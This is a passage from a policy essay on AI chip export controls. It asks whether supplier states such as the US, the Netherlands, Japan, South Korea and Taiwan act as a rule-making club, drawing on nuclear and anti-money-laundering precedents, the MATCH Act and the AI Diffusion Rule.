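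This imbalance has sources besides chips. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes authority over AI as centralized in a few technology companies and Western governments. It emphasizes the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt European Union rules because the European market is too big to ignore. The paper also reports resistance. In 2024 the African Union adopted its own AI strategy, which is not binding but treats damage to the environment and to African values as separate kinds of risk. By July 2025, thirteen African countries had national strategies or draft policies. A holder of the dispersal view could fairly say that outsiders were already following other people's technology rules before anyone proposed using chips to enforce them. A critic would answer that a company can leave the European market and still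 operate elsewhere, but cannot operate anywhere without chips.

### What outside governments say

China's premier, Li Qiang, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Cyprus Mail's *China's premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025) notes that Li did not name the United States but listed a shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent among the challenges. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organization, which China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presents as a way to make AI governance more open and equitable. China is the main target of the allies' controls, so it has an obvious interest in describing them as a wrong done to everyone. It is also a large power that limits its own exports when this suits it, as it did with gallium.

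Countries with less at stake in that rivalry make related complaints. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from the General Assembly in September 2026. Pakistan supported calls to slow development of the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said a "common international legal framework for AI" was long overdue and called for a UN convention. Days later, Reuters reported that developing countries wanted a greater role in shaping the rules (*Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, Dunya News, 2026).

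The Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, met the same week. Its foreign ministers' *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) reaffirmed "the principles of equality among States" and non-interference in one another's affairs. These general principles predate any dispute over chips, but a group that says it represents two thirds of the world's nations would probably invoke them against a supplier club. Groups outside government have gone further. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) called for an approach to AI led by the Global South.

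African officials often sound more practical. Lacina Koné, who leads Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, considers compute the foundation of digital sovereignty. But according to The Decoder, Koné also said that Africa was open to deals with any supplier that could deliver the chips. For a government in that position, getting chips on someone else's terms may be better than getting none. In its statement, Pakistan similarly accepts that somebody should slow frontier AI but objects to having no part in deciding how.

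Some objections come from inside the alliance. France's AI Commission complained that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would "contribute to reinforcing American dominance by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities". *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024), which supports compute governance, quotes this complaint and names France, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as countries that might be reluctant to join an American-led system. South Korea is on the list even though its memory chips make it a supplier state. At the UN in 2026, its president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits. If South Korea used its leverage to secure that, the suppliers would be less like a single ruling bloc than the legislature view implies.

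Since the 2024 count, the UN has given these governments a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session on July 6 and 7, 2026. That same month, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) described persistent barriers to equal access. The session let outside states speak about AI in general but gave them no vote on who may buy chips.

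### Abuse, and who could complain about it

Sastry and colleagues, who make the standard case for compute governance, also warn at length that it is a "double-edged sword" that can promote safety but can also entrench authoritarian regimes and prop up the powerful. Companies might capture the regulator and use it against competitors. A government might use its control to suppress dissent or preserve existing inequalities. A remote off switch for chips might fall into the wrong hands.

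Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails. Regulators should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, protect privacy, and use compute controls only for harms so great that punishment afterwards would be useless. They should also review which technologies they control at least once a year. The fifth guardrail is legal protection against misuse, for which the paper's suggestions include public comment on draft rules, whistleblower protection, inspectors inside the regulator and court review.

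These are sensible protections, but the last group is explicitly domestic. An American company could challenge a bad rule in an American court, but an outside state's health ministry that was refused chips for a hospital system could at best complain through diplomatic channels. A supplier state could open its procedures to foreign governments, and a defender of the dispersal view could support that change without giving up that view.

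Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, looks at 20 technical ways to monitor or restrict AI chips and finds that the strongest would also raise the strongest political objections. Remote shutdown, chips that work only in approved locations and hardware-enforced licenses would put critical infrastructure "in the hands of a small number of chip-producing states". Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a common model for AI proposals, which inspects countries that have agreed to inspection and cannot switch off their reactors. A supplier state with a remote switch could shut down another country's chips long after the sale, even if that country had never agreed to this.

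No supplier has that power yet. Ansari says remote shutdown still needs research and development, and considers it politically speculative. Some of these controls would need hardware that meters a chip's use. Ansari cites an estimate that this hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to be in enough chips. One proposal would spread the authority by requiring all or most of a chosen group of governments to approve certain training runs, but nobody has worked out a detailed design. Without such mechanisms, a supplier can refuse the next shipment but has little control over chips that an outside state already owns and operates itself, so that state's dependence comes largely from its need to keep buying.

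### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Exporters have formed rule-making clubs before. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven exporters began to meet privately in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. No buyers took part. The group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had fifteen member governments by 1978, when the IAEA published the guidelines they had agreed on.

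The guidelines set conditions for every sale to a country without nuclear weapons. The buyer had to promise not to make explosives, accept the agency's inspections of what it had bought, guard the material, and pass it on only under the same conditions. The suppliers also agreed to be cautious about selling technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. In 1992 they extended the required inspections from the goods sold to all of the buyer's nuclear activities, including any it had developed itself. People who hold the legislature view would expect chip conditions to grow in the same way.

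Each member applies the guidelines through its own export licenses, not under a treaty, and a buyer that rejects them gets no supplies. The United States adopted the stricter condition early, in a 1978 law, and applied it to an existing agreement to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station near Mumbai. American deliveries stopped in 1980. France, another member, took over the supply two years later, which spared India the full effect.

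Developing countries objected that the suppliers had rewritten the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the suppliers had privately added their own conditions to it. An IAEA committee began trying in 1980 to agree on terms of supply that both buyers and sellers could accept, but gave up in 1987.

Countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group gained a say in its decisions mostly by becoming suppliers. Argentina, South Africa and Brazil joined in the 1990s and China in 2004, and the group has grown to 48 members. It decides by consensus, so each member has a veto. But it considers whether an applicant can supply nuclear goods, so a country that only buys them has little chance of joining.

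In 2008 the group made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. The United States wanted to sell India civilian reactors, but India had never joined the treaty and did not accept inspection of its entire program. Several small members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, opposed the exemption but gave in under American pressure. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its moratorium on testing. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and did not get it. India is still not a member of the group because China has opposed its application.

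Outside states could conclude from this that the club's rules are not fixed, since a large country that is friendly with a powerful state can negotiate its own terms. They could also conclude that the rules other countries face depend partly on which states those countries are friendly with.

Nuclear supply differs from chip supply in ways that support both sides of the argument. Most nuclear buyers joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which already required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of their whole program, so by 2008 the stricter condition added a real burden for only a few countries. No treaty of that kind exists for AI, so conditions on chips would start with less consent from buyers. They could also intrude further, since a country can get its electricity from something other than a reactor, while AI is becoming part of most kinds of work.

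However, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group set conditions to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and left other countries to decide whether to build reactors, who should own them and what electricity should cost. If chip suppliers likewise limited their conditions to catastrophic risks, as Chips for Peace proposes, most AI law would remain national. Over about fifteen years, the nuclear conditions widened but remained focused on one danger. Keeping chip conditions this narrow would be harder, because the same chip can train a chatbot, a weapon or a medical system.

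### The Financial Action Task Force

The money-laundering rules are a better precedent for the legislature view, because they changed what parliaments did at home. The G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their 1989 summit in Paris, with fifteen countries and the European Commission as its first members. Within a year, the members had written forty recommendations, which called for governments to make money laundering a crime, have banks identify their customers and require reports of suspicious transactions. The task force has revised the recommendations several times and added terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001.

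The FATF now has about 40 members, but some 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Many did so under pressure. In 2000 the task force published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Panama, Israel and Russia. It listed 23 in all, and had removed every one by 2006, after they changed their laws or practices. Today it maintains a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous.

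The FATF's lists work because banks and investors treat a listed country as a greater risk, even though the FATF cannot fine anyone. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. A finance minister facing a loss of that size will usually find parliamentary time for the laws the FATF wants.

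Small financial centers complained that the FATF was a club of rich countries judging them by standards they had not helped to write, while its own members escaped the list. Developing countries raised similar objections at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. In 2002 the FATF agreed not to start a new round of listings so that the Fund and the Bank would join in assessing countries by a common method. The present lists grew out of a later procedure, which also covers members. Türkiye and South Africa have both been on the grey list while members. The United States has not, although a 2016 evaluation gave it the lowest possible mark on knowing who really owns its companies.

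Pakistan's experience with the Financial Action Task Force shows how a country can be affected when its rival belongs to a body that judges it. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and passed a series of laws to get off it. India is a full member of the task force, while Pakistan belongs only to the regional body for Asia and the Pacific. In 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, credited the Indian government with keeping Pakistan on the list. Pakistan's leaders took this as proof of their claim that the listing was politically motivated. A country with that experience has good reason to worry about "gatekeeping" in AI.

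Non-members have gradually gained some say in the FATF over about 35 years, though the full members still make the decisions. Nine regional bodies, which cover almost all non-members, take part in its meetings as associate members. Large developing economies such as China, India, Brazil and Indonesia have joined. In 2024 the FATF began inviting individual non-members as guests, starting with the Cayman Islands and Senegal, and changed its criteria so that the least developed countries are less likely to face a listing review.

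Defenders of the dispersal view can point to the same history, since O'Keefe's Chips for Peace follows the task force's model of common standards and national laws. They are right that the standards cover one field of policy, that most governments have their own reasons to dislike money laundering, and that few people would describe the task force as a world government. But the number of parliaments involved is weak evidence of how many governments decided what the law should contain.

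Refusing a country chips puts pressure on it more slowly than financial sanctions do. Sanctions hurt a country continuously, because its banks need foreign partners every day. A country refused chips can still use the ones it has, so the pressure builds as its hardware ages and other countries move ahead. That gives states outside the supplier group more time to resist or find other suppliers.

The FATF publishes its standards, evaluates countries against them, lists a country only if its members agree, and gives each grey-listed country an action plan for getting off the list. By contrast, one office in one capital can deny a chip license. An outside state might therefore prefer a formal club of suppliers, such as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, to the case-by-case licensing it already faces.

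## Can chip-making allies refuse Washington?

The dispersal view and the legislature view both treat the supplier states as a group. On a third view, the single-state view, the United States alone holds power over AI chips, and the other suppliers carry out its decisions.

Scott Alexander assumes something like this in *Introducing Plan A*. The essay calls the other chip-making countries "client states kept on very short leashes" when arguing that the United States and China could together easily control new AI chips.

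Alexander does not defend the phrase, but there are good reasons for it. American export law reaches Dutch machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese processors, and the threat of a denial order makes that law hard to ignore. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend on the United States for protection against their neighbors, and the Netherlands depends on it through NATO. A government in that position might have a veto but never dare to use it.

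When an ally restricts sales, it is hard to tell whether it is obeying Washington or agrees with it. The Dutch and Japanese governments have their own worries about China, so they might have restricted some sales even without being asked. The informative cases are those where an ally and Washington wanted different things.

### The record under pressure

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a license to send an EUV machine to a customer in China, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. American officials looked for a legal way to stop the sale. According to a Reuters investigation published in January 2020, they audited the machine and found that its American content fell below the 25 percent threshold needed to block it. So Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch instead, and White House officials gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on the risks when he visited in July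 2019. The Dutch government then declined to renew ASML's license. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

The Dutch had a real veto in this case, because Washington had no legal power to block the sale. But they used their veto as Washington wanted.

In October 2022 the United States barred American firms from supplying equipment for advanced chip production in China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA faced limits that the Dutch firm ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron did not, and American officials spent months asking the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar ones. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced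 immersion lithography machines in September. Neither country's rules named China.

The Dutch rules were narrower than Washington wanted. They left out the NXT:1980Di, an older ASML machine that the United States then brought under its own law. American officials also kept intervening in individual sales. At the start of 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a license for two newer models, and Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had asked the company to cancel some of its deliveries to China.

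In December 2024, the United States added versions of the foreign direct product rule that cover chipmaking equipment. It exempted more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption left the Dutch and Japanese governments in charge of their own exports, but both had already adopted controls similar to the American ones, and Washington could withdraw the exemption at any time.

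South Korea has had less freedom to refuse. The same package of rules required American licenses for high-bandwidth memory going to China, including memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea, although the government there had no such control of its own. Both companies also need American permission to run their factories in China, where Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an and SK Hynix makes memory chips in Wuxi and Dalian. The 2022 rules threatened to cut these plants off from American equipment, but the Commerce Department gave the companies a one-year reprieve and then, in 2023, open-ended permission to import what they needed.

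The department withdrew that permission in August 2025, effective at the end of the year. It said it would license equipment to keep the plants running but not to expand or upgrade them. In December it gave both companies licenses for 2026. South Korea's leverage in memory chips did not prevent these changes. Its government and companies obtained exceptions, but they had to ask again each time the terms changed.

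Taiwan is the chip-making ally that depends most on American protection, and the one whose factories the United States needs most. In 2025, five years after American rules ended TSMC's advanced work for Huawei, Taiwan's government added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers. Under a January 2026 trade agreement described in the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and their government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit. Taiwanese companies could avoid certain American tariffs only by investing in production in the United States.

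Yet Taiwan does not simply do as Washington asks. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, and Taiwan has called moving that much capacity "impossible". Only one of TSMC's six planned Arizona factories was operating in May, when the Stimson Center published an analysis of the issue. Although Washington has strong leverage over Taiwan, the analysis concludes that the United States could not secure the AI supply chain without Taiwan's cooperation.

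### The MATCH Act

The clearest test so far is the MATCH Act, which Congress was still considering in early December 2026. Republican Representative Michael Baumgartner and ten cosponsors from both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in April. Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, James Risch and Chuck Schumer introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) eleven days later.

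The House bill would give allies that make important chipmaking equipment 150 days to match American controls. American diplomats would start negotiating at once. At the deadline, officials would have to either certify that every ally had complied or send Congress a list of those that had not. They would then have to apply American controls to equipment from the listed countries.

An ally would have to ban sales of certain equipment to anyone in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. The equipment includes all immersion lithography machines, regardless of precision, and several kinds of tools for etching chips and depositing materials on them. The ban would exempt factories that foreign companies already own in China, protecting Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. The ally would also have to stop its firms from supplying or servicing listed Chinese factories, including those of SMIC, Huawei and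 the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

American officials could extend the existing extraterritorial rules to foreign machines or restrict the supply of essential components for them. ASML would be vulnerable to a component restriction because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for ASML's machines.

Baumgartner later offered a softer version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for a committee meeting on April 22.

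| Provision | As introduced | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match American controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| License applications for new equipment | Officials refuse them | Officials presume refusal |
| Servicing at listed Chinese factories | License required, and officials refuse it | License required |
| Expiry of the law | After five years | After five years |

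In both versions, the United States could lift its controls on an ally's equipment once the ally had adopted matching ones. If the ally later weakened its controls, American officials would have 60 days to reimpose theirs. The substitute counts lenient licensing as weakening. The Dutch government could therefore keep issuing licenses to ASML only as long as it made roughly the decisions Washington would have made.

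Statements by the bill's supporters are evidence against the single-state view. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Rep. Baumgartner, quotes Ricketts complaining that American restrictions on this equipment are stronger than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". Congress would not need to threaten the Netherlands and Japan if they already did whatever the United States wanted. More than three years after the 2023 controls, ASML was still selling some immersion machines to China and servicing the ones it had sold there.

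CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon as the bill's primary targets. The Dutch have fought it hardest in public. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that by June, Dutch ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss it. In November the foreign ministry told POLITICO that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) adds that the cabinet was nonetheless preparing for the bill to pass.

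ASML expects China to account for around 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from about a third in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Dutch government prefers to decide on licenses case by case.

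Sjoerdsma also accused Washington of a double standard, because it still allowed some advanced AI chips to go to China while demanding tighter controls from its allies. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the minister as saying "That doesn't add up". The day before the debate, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers had issued a declaration reaffirming the value of talks between them on export controls.

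Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, and several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterward that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, is the source for this account and summarizes reporting by POLITICO. Germany has its own reasons to object, since the ASML suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are German.

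The Dutch parliament then wrote to American lawmakers, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Two days later, The Hague Insider reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten would appeal to Congress directly (*Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

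The bill's chances in Congress had meanwhile improved. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes a move in July to add it to the annual defense bill with two other measures on chips and China. According to Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, the bill had seemed unlikely to become law until November, when a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China strengthened supporters of tighter controls.

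Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the negotiators needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but as of December 5 it had not passed this one. The negotiators had not released the final text either, so the deadline for allies could still have been 150 days, 240 days or something else. Another of the three measures would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would partly answer Sjoerdsma's complaint about a double standard.

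According to a Reuters report that Ma cites, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce the MATCH Act if it passes, and to work with the EU to limit its effects, possibly through countermeasures. Reiners thinks the White House would have discretion over how aggressively to apply the law, and that President Trump might not apply its toughest parts. That could spare ASML for a time, but the U.S. government would still make the decision.

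### Earlier refusals

European governments have defied American export controls before, and in 1982 they largely succeeded. In June of that year the Reagan administration extended its sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to European subsidiaries of American firms and to European companies that used American technology under license. France ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain ordered several firms to honor their contracts. In a related case, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of another Texan company to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union, ruling that international law gave the United States no right to forbid the sale. Washington issued denial orders against some of the European firms but lifted the sanctions in November.

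European governments were less successful in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened to punish foreign companies that did business there. The EU used a 1996 law, the blocking statute, to forbid European companies to comply with the American sanctions. The oil company Total, the shipping company Maersk and many others left Iran anyway, because they couldn't risk losing access to American banks and customers.

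The two cases suggest that an ally's refusal does little good if its companies have more to fear from Washington than from their own government. ASML's position seems closer to Total's than to Dresser-France's, since it needs a steady supply of American parts for the machines it sells worldwide. But the United States needs ASML much more than it ever needed Total. A denial order that crippled ASML would also cut off the supply of lithography machines and spare parts to Intel and to TSMC's Arizona plants. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a restriction on components for machines bound for China, are therefore more believable threats.

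### Measuring a veto

The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, can make the difference between the three views more exact. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed it in 1954 to study committees and legislatures. Suppose that players approve a proposal one after another, and that every order is equally likely. A player is decisive if its approval is the one that makes the proposal pass. A player's index is the share of all orderings in which it is decisive.

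For player *i* among *n* players, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include *i*, and |S| is the number of players in the group. v(S) is 1 if the group's approval is enough to permit a sale, and 0 otherwise. The second bracket is therefore 1 only when *i*'s approval changes the outcome. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which the members of S, and nobody else, come before *i*.

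Suppose that the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan must all approve the sale of an AI chip. The last country to approve is always decisive. The five can approve in 120 possible orders, and each country comes last in 24, so each is decisive in one-fifth of them. If the four allies always follow Washington, its approval is enough, and it is decisive in every order.

| Who decides | United States | Allies | Buyer |
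|---|---|---|---|
| All five suppliers, independently | 1/5 | 1/5 each | 0 |
| The US, the Netherlands and Japan independently, while South Korea and Taiwan follow the US | 1/3 | Netherlands and Japan 1/3 each, the others 0 | 0 |
| The US, with all the allies following | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The Netherlands alone, for a machine that American law does not reach | 0 | Netherlands 1 | 0 |
| The Netherlands and the US, for a machine that an extraterritorial rule covers | 1/2 | Netherlands 1/2 | 0 |

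The buyer always scores zero because the vote decides whether it may buy, and its own wishes never change the result. This supports the objection about consent in the legislature view, even when power is spread evenly among the suppliers.

The index also shows how much power an ally can lose to an extraterritorial rule. For the NXT:1980Di, the Dutch score fell from 1 to 1/2 when the United States claimed authority over the machine in 2023. The Dutch regained the full score in September 2024 by listing that type of machine themselves, as Washington wanted.

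That result is misleading because the index measures only a government's formal right to decide, not the pressures and incentives that affect its decision. The Netherlands scored 1 on the EUV sale in 2019 and still gave way to American lobbying. An ally with a high score can also have little freedom if Washington offers tariff relief or military protection in return for blocking a sale, or threatens to withdraw them.

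The analysis also leaves out alternative suppliers and customers. A veto is weaker if the buyer can get a similar chip or machine elsewhere, and stronger if the seller can easily find other customers. Assuming that every order of approval is equally likely is convenient but unrealistic, because Washington usually moves first and the allies respond.

The index also gives each government the same score for its power to stop a sale as for its power to permit one. When five governments must all agree to a sale, each scores 1/5 on both, although any one of them can stop the sale alone.

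### Easier to refuse than to permit

Most of the disputes in this record began because an ally wanted to permit a sale that the United States wanted to stop. The ally's veto over its own exports does not help it in these cases. Even if the Dutch licensed every ASML machine that China ordered, an American rule could still block the deliveries. The allies have delayed and narrowed American demands, won exceptions, and for several years have permitted sales that many in Congress opposed. They have more independence than the phrase "client states" suggests, but each American rule that reaches their exports reduces it.

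Their power to refuse is more secure. No American law can make the Dutch government license an export, and the MATCH Act would not change that. An ally could in principle use this power against the United States, for instance by withholding lithography machines from American factories until Washington accepted some limit on its own AI projects. On the dispersal view, allies must be able to do this to restrain the strongest supplier. None has openly threatened it over chips, and the three Asian allies would risk their main source of military protection. The countermeasures the Dutch have raised with the EU would be a cautious first step.

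The number of governments that decide independently therefore depends on the product. For lithography machines there are at least two, since the Dutch have often disagreed with Washington and sometimes acted on that disagreement. For finished AI chips the number is closer to one, because American law covers nearly all of them and neither Taiwan nor South Korea has yet blocked a sale that the United States wanted.

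More independence among the allies would not necessarily help outside states. A Dutch or Korean government that defied Washington could not get them a chip that American law forbade, but it could add conditions of its own. If the United States required safety tests and South Korea wanted business for its cloud companies in return for memory chips, a buyer in Brazil would have to satisfy both. With five fully independent suppliers, the buyer might have to satisfy five sets of demands.

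## Does the power to withhold chips become a power to make rules?

A government does not make law for another country by refusing to sell it chips, but it comes closer when it sells only on the condition that buyers behave in certain ways afterward. American policy on AI chips has included both refusals and conditional sales, so the view that chip controls amount to lawmaking fits some measures much better than others.

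### When a condition becomes a law

In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the English jurist John Austin used corn exports to explain the difference between a law and a particular command. If Parliament banned the export of corn, it would be making a law, because the ban would cover every act of that kind. If it only ordered officials to stop corn already loaded on ships, to meet a shortage, it would be giving a particular command.

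Legislation is general, and it usually lasts until it is repealed, governs how people act, and carries penalties. Suppose the United States bans sales of AI chips to Chinese companies. The ban is a law for Nvidia, which faces punishment if it sells, but only a refusal for a Chinese company, which may do what it likes with any chips it finds elsewhere. If the United States instead requires every foreign data center with American chips to vet its staff, it is regulating the data centers too.

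One could object that a buyer can always refuse the terms. The US Supreme Court has faced the same problem in disputes between Congress and the states. In 1984 Congress told the states to raise their drinking age to 21 or lose about 5 percent of their federal highway money. The court allowed this in 1987, reasoning that a state could afford to refuse. In 2012 it considered a threat to take all federal Medicaid money, more than a tenth of a typical state's budget, from states that would not expand that health program. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head", and the court blocked it.

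The states were formally free to refuse both times, but refusing would have cost them far more in 2012. Likewise, a condition on chip sales is an ordinary commercial term unless the buying country has no other supplier, in which case it is close to a law.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to govern AI through chips came a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export the most advanced AI chips anywhere, with exceptions that varied by country. It also placed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it.

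| Group | Members | Advanced AI chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favored | The US, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the UK | Generally no license, if the buyer certified that it would follow certain rules | Generally no license |
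| Middle | Most other countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | Small orders without a license, larger ones up to a cap, more for approved data centers | Refusal presumed, except for companies from favored countries |
| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and others | Existing bans continued | Refusal presumed |

All five of the usual supplier states were in the favored group, but only ten of the European Union's 27 members were. The bureau said it chose countries whose governments acted to prevent diversion of the technology, and where companies would use AI to advance security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), India and Israel complained about being left out. The rule described no way for a country to move into a more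 favored group.

The caps counted total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. A middle country's allowance for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. Washington could double this if the country's government promised to protect the chips. A single buyer could also receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and these did not count toward the national total.

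Companies that wanted more could apply for approval as trusted data center operators. An approved company from the middle group could have the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in a given country at the start of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau set these limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. An American agency was deciding how far behind the leaders an Indian or Brazilian company would have to stay. Renting computing power from approved operators would not have helped much, because they needed the bureau's permission to train the most advanced models for companies from outside the favored group.

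Large cloud companies from favored countries faced percentage limits on where they could put their chips. An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least half of them in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in middle countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. Amazon or Microsoft might have wanted to exceed that limit in India, and the Indian government might have welcomed it, but neither the company nor the government could have authorized it.

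### What approved data centers had to do

The conditions for approval are the best evidence for the legislature view because they governed conduct abroad in great detail. An approved data center could not have windows in its server areas. It needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. It had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. It also had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and certain Chinese networking equipment, report its chips to the US government twice a year, keep records for five years and cooperate with American audits.

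Other conditions were closer to public policy. Even operators that were not American had to follow American limits on investing in Chinese technology. Operators had to make sure nobody used the chips for human rights abuses or "repression of democracy", including censorship and unlawful surveillance. A data center in Vietnam, where the law requires internet companies to remove material the government bans, might have had to choose between obeying local law and keeping its chip supply. Operators also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. The rule did not specify who might try, but the host government is an obvious possibility.

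An operator that broke these conditions could lose its approval in one country or worldwide, along with its chip allocation and future licenses. American export law also allows prison terms of up to 20 years for willful violations.

The rule reached furthest in its controls on model weights. It covered closed models, whose weights are not published, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. If a company in Brazil had trained such a model on Nvidia chips, American export law would have applied to the model because of the chips. The company would have needed a license to give the weights even to another Brazilian company, and the bureau would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. Yet the company could have published the weights for anyone to download, since the rule exempted open models. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one,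 so the controls would have covered fewer closed models as open models improved.

The AI Diffusion Rule passes most of the test for legislation because it was general, had no expiry date, regulated conduct and carried penalties. Its scope was narrow for such a long rule, and the bureau expected it to produce only about 800 more filings. A university or hospital with a few hundred chips would hardly have been affected, and people everywhere outside the embargoed countries could still have used the best American models over the internet. But for anyone who wanted to build a frontier model in a middle-group country, it would have been the most important law.

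Few people had any say in the rule. American law exempts export rules from the usual requirement to publish a draft and take comments first. The bureau did invite comments, but they were due on May 15, 2025, the day companies had to start complying. The bureau also didn't need any ally's agreement, because American law already covered nearly all advanced AI chips, including those from Taiwan.

### Who stopped it

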